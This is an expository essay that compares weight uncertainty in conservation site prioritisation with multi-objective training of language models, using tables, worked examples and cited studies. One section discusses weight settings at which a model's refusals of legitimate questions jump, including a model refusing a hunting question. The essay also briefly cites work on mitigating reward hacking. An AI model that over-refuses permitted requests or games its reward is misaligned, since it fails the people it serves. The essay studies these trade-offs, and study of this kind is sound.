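Cardoso (2015), in *Spatial data and modelling for the prioritisation of conservation areas*, ranked land for plant conservation in the Alps of the Swiss canton of Vaud, using two of Zonation's removal rules and four weighting schemes. The schemes weighted species equally, from 1 to 6 by Red List status, three times as heavily if they were legally protected, or by Red List status with a bonus for legal protection. Different maps could give similar results for biodiversity, but some areas ranked high under every strategy. It makes sense for the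 agency to buy those areas first if it expects the argument over weights to continue.

### How often a site is selected

Selection frequency is how often each planning unit appears across a set of plans, and it can be shown on a map. *Key agroecosystems for the conservation of amphibians and reptiles in Europe* counted selections over 1,000 Marxan runs in each of four scenarios that treated costs and connectivity differently. The patterns were generally consistent across the scenarios. For amphibians, the most frequently selected farmland was in Italy and Hungary.

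Comparing scenarios with different weights matters more here than the number of runs, because a thousand runs with the same weights can reveal alternatives but not the effect of changing the weights. *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning* also warns that selection frequency mixes a site's importance with how well the random search converged. To learn about the weights, a planner should draw them from the defensible range, solve the problem as exactly as possible for each draw, and count how often each site is selected.

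Even a reliable count doesn't produce a plan. Suppose six equally expensive sites hold these species, and the agency can afford two sites.

| Site | Species | Share of complete plans that include it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | a, b | 50% |
| S2 | b, c | 50% |
| S3 | c, d | 25% |
| S4 | a, d | 25% |
| S5 | c, d | 25% |
| S6 | a, d | 25% |

Four pairs of sites cover all four species: S1 with S3 or S5, and S2 with S4 or S6. S1 and S2 are selected most often, but together they miss species d. Every complete plan needs a site with d, but four sites have it, so each of those is selected less often.

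*Ecosystem Services in Conservation Planning* reports two results from Marxan's 500 restarts. One is the lowest-scoring plan that meets every target, which an agency could carry out. The other is the "summed solution", the number of restarts that selected each planning unit. An agency can use these counts to decide where to start, but it has to optimize again after each purchase.

### Replacement cost

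In 2006, Mar Cabeza and Atte Moilanen proposed a more direct measure of a site's importance, called *replacement cost*. It measures how much worse the best plan becomes when the planner has to exclude or include certain sites. The loss can be biological, such as a missed target, or the extra money needed to meet every target.

In the original four-site example, losing S1 to a developer has an exclusion cost of zero, because the planner can optimize again and switch to S2 and S4. Losing only S2 also has an exclusion cost of zero. If the developer buys both, the best remaining pair misses species b, so losing both has an exclusion cost of one species. Planners therefore can't find the exclusion cost of losing several sites by adding up their individual exclusion costs.

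Forced inclusion can also greatly increase the land a plan needs. When Pressey and Nicholls kept the existing reserves in western New South Wales, they needed 44% more land. That increase is an inclusion cost, although they measured it 17 years before the term appeared.

Replacement cost takes more computing than selection frequency because it requires a new optimization for every site or group of sites. When the weights are uncertain, the planner also has to repeat those optimizations at several weights. There is a strong case for protecting a site whose replacement cost is high at every weight tested. If it is high at only one, a dispute over the site is about whether that weight is right.

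### How wrong the weight can be

*Info-gap analysis* starts from a best guess instead of a range. The planner states the lowest acceptable total, then calculates how far off the guess could be before each plan falls below that total. Suppose the coastal agency's best guess for w is 0.55.

| Lowest acceptable total | A is acceptable if w is | B | C is acceptable if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 0.375 | always acceptable | at most 0.625 |
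| 6 | at least 0.5 | never acceptable | at most 0.5 |

If the agency needs a total of 5, B is the safest choice because no error in w can make it fail. If it needs 6, only A qualifies at the best guess, and A can tolerate an error of just 0.05. The agency now has to specify what total is good enough instead of how wide the range is. A poor initial guess can also be misleading, because the method measures errors outward from it.

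Moilanen and others applied the method to reserve selection in 2006 to deal with uncertain data. A planner can apply it to species maps by discounting places where predictions are unreliable. Suppose a model gives site P a habitat score of 0.8 with a typical error of 0.3, and site Q a score of 0.7 with a typical error of 0.1. P has the higher initial score, but Q ranks higher if the planner subtracts more than half of each site's typical error from its score.

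Such uncertainty can change which areas a plan prioritizes. Giakoumi and colleagues mapped white sharks in the Mediterranean with two statistical models that used the same data. When they used prioritizr to protect 60% of the sharks' distribution on each map, with the same costs, they got contrasting priority areas, a difference that varying only the weights would not have revealed.

### Training for the worst weights

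Drawing the weights at random during training doesn't protect an AI developer who is unsure of them from a bad choice. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a model that isn't given the drawn weights learns to maximize its average return over them. For a plain weighted sum, as with stakeholders' weights, this is the same as using the average weights. If those are at a breakpoint, the result is as fragile as before.

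Worst-case training instead keeps shifting the weights to lower the policy's total while updating the policy to raise it. Policies have an advantage over reserve plans here because they can mix options. In an example from *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one action earns 3 points per step on one objective and nothing on the other, and a second action does the reverse. Either action alone has a worst-case value of zero, while choosing each half the time averages 1.5 points per step on both objectives.

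In the same example, the worst weights for the policy are equal weights, where the two actions tie. A developer who finds those weights and then trains an ordinary policy on them can therefore end up with either extreme, and a worst-case value of zero. The method in the paper adds a regularizing term to recover the mix. As before, a good average doesn't guarantee that any single response is balanced.

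*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies worst-case training to simulations of traffic and a pandemic. In the traffic simulation, the adversary shifts weight among speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The paper plots these weights during training, which is useful because a designer can then check whether the policy is being trained on weights that anybody would defend.

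*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the least favourable reward weights while a language model writes, without changing the model. In the main tests, the model drafted 16 candidates for the next 16 tokens, and separate networks predicted how each would eventually score on each reward. The method calculated the weights from these predictions and kept the candidate with the highest weighted total before moving on to the next 16 tokens.

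The comparison used each response's lower score on helpfulness or harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method beat the original model 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights did so 57.6% of the time. With about a thousand prompts, chance could produce a gap that small. The gap was larger when reward models did the scoring, but the lowest scores of both methods fell as the number of objectives rose towards ten. The method has a setting that controls how far the weights concentrate on one objective, so using it still requires judgement.

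### One model for many weights

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used an adversary for a different purpose, to choose the weights a model trains on. Their model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, takes the weights from its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The adversary favours weights on which the model currently performs worst.

The adversary chooses a spread of weights rather than the single worst one. Lee and colleagues explain that the worst weight can jump as the model improves, which would make training shift abruptly between parts of the range. They also give the adversary each response's approximate rank on each reward instead of its raw score, because a reward with larger numbers would otherwise dominate.

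The table gives the weighted total at the weights where results were worst, averaged over five runs. Panacea is a single model trained on a fixed spread of weights, and Bone Soups blends several trained models.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weights | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |

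The adversary helped a great deal on the first two tasks but not on summaries, where the two rewards were almost independent and there was little trade-off to learn. Training took about 9 processor-hours, compared with 102 for separate models at 11 settings. No fixed spread of weights worked well on every task. A spread concentrated near equal weights was the best of three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

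These figures are worst-case values, and measuring regret instead could lead to a different conclusion. If a model gave the best coastal plan at every weight, its lowest total would be 6, at w = 0.5, even though it would have no regret there. An adversary that searches for low totals may therefore focus on weights where no better plan exists.

A theoretical result suggests that covering every weighting need not take much more data than covering one. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies tasks with a limited number of states and a simulator that the learner can query freely. The data needed to find a near-optimal policy for every weighting of m objectives grows at most in proportion to 1 + log m, so going from two objectives to ten roughly doubles the bound. This is encouraging, but training a language model is a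 far larger problem than the tasks in the proof, so the result doesn't predict how much data that would take.

### Several policies to choose from

A developer can also train a small set of policies and let people choose among them. The *convex coverage set* is the smallest set that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses it as a compact summary of the trade-offs. In the Minecart simulation, seven policies would be enough. For the coastal plans, the set is A and C, which has no regret at any weight but leaves out the compromise plan.

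Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, built portfolios of policies that can include compromises. They varied the rule for combining different groups' rewards, from the plain average to the reward of the worst-off group, and note that small changes in the rule can produce very different policies. One of their cases was a mobile health programme for mothers in India, where health workers can phone only a limited number of them each week.

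They scored each portfolio at the rule it served worst, as a share of the best result available.

| Policies in the portfolio | Health calls | Simulated disaster relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

For the health calls, one well-chosen policy scored within 8% of the best under every rule. Seven well-chosen policies reached 100.0% of the best score, while seven picked at random reached only 66.7%. "Best" means the best of a fixed collection of trained policies, so a policy outside the collection could do better. In a third case, a simulated taxi service, a portfolio of eight policies scored lower than a portfolio of three, probably because of randomness in training. The study varied fairness rules rather than the weights in a weighted sum, but a developer could build a portfolio across weights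 in the same way.

Someone still has to pick a policy from the portfolio, but they can compare what each one does for older and younger mothers instead of debating a formula.

### Where the models agree

The nearest AI equivalent of selection frequency would be to give the same prompts to models trained with different weights and count how often they act alike. Researchers seem to have done little of this so far, but an example from Lee and colleagues shows what it might reveal. They asked their model which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it gave a list. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. On this prompt, a dispute over harmlessness weights between 0 and 0.5 would hardly matter, but somewhere above 0.5 the answer changes to a refusal.

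Suppose a developer trains five models with weights spanning the defensible range, and they act alike on 920 of 1,000 prompts. The 80 prompts where they differ are the ones to show stakeholders. Agreement on the other 920 is limited evidence that the behavior is right, because models trained on the same flawed reward can make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues also warn that a model may perform about equally under all weights because its behavior doesn't depend on them.

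A planner can buy the sites that appear in every good plan and leave the rest for later. Developers can't similarly release only the behaviour on which five models agree, because a single set of parameters produces all of a model's behaviour. Retraining a model to change its answers about hunting may also change its answers about medicine. Developers could send some prompts to one model and some to another, but each would still be a complete model that can behave unexpectedly on a prompt nobody tested.

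### The record to leave

Giakoumi and colleagues report that planning studies often understate the uncertainty from input data and users' decisions. A written record lets other people see those decisions and reconsider them. The table shows example records for the coastal agency and an imaginary language model. The agency's record assumes that its stakeholders defend habitat weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

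| Entry | Coastal agency | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Habitat and fishing income; tourism left out for lack of data | Helpfulness and harmlessness; effects of long-term use left out |
| Scales | 0 to 10, with endpoints fixed before scoring | Each reward's mean and spread on a fixed set of answers |
| Source of weights | Swing weighting with 100 stakeholders, in two groups | Interviews with users and safety staff |
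| Range tested | Habitat weight from 0.3 to 0.7 | Ratios from 1:3 to 3:1, with three training runs at each |
| Breakpoints found | 0.5, where the best total switches from C to A | Between 1:1 and 2:1 for harmlessness, where refusals jump |
| Who loses at each | Above 0.5, fishers; below it, people who value the habitat | Above it, people with legitimate questions; below it, people whom dangerous answers could harm |
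| Choice and reason | B, with a largest regret of 2.1 against 3.2 for A or C | 1:1, with human review of the prompts on which the models disagree |
| What triggers a retest | A new plan, B's scores falling below 4.4, or agreement on a range inside 0.44 to 0.56 | A new reward, starting model or tool, or a rise in complaints about refusals |
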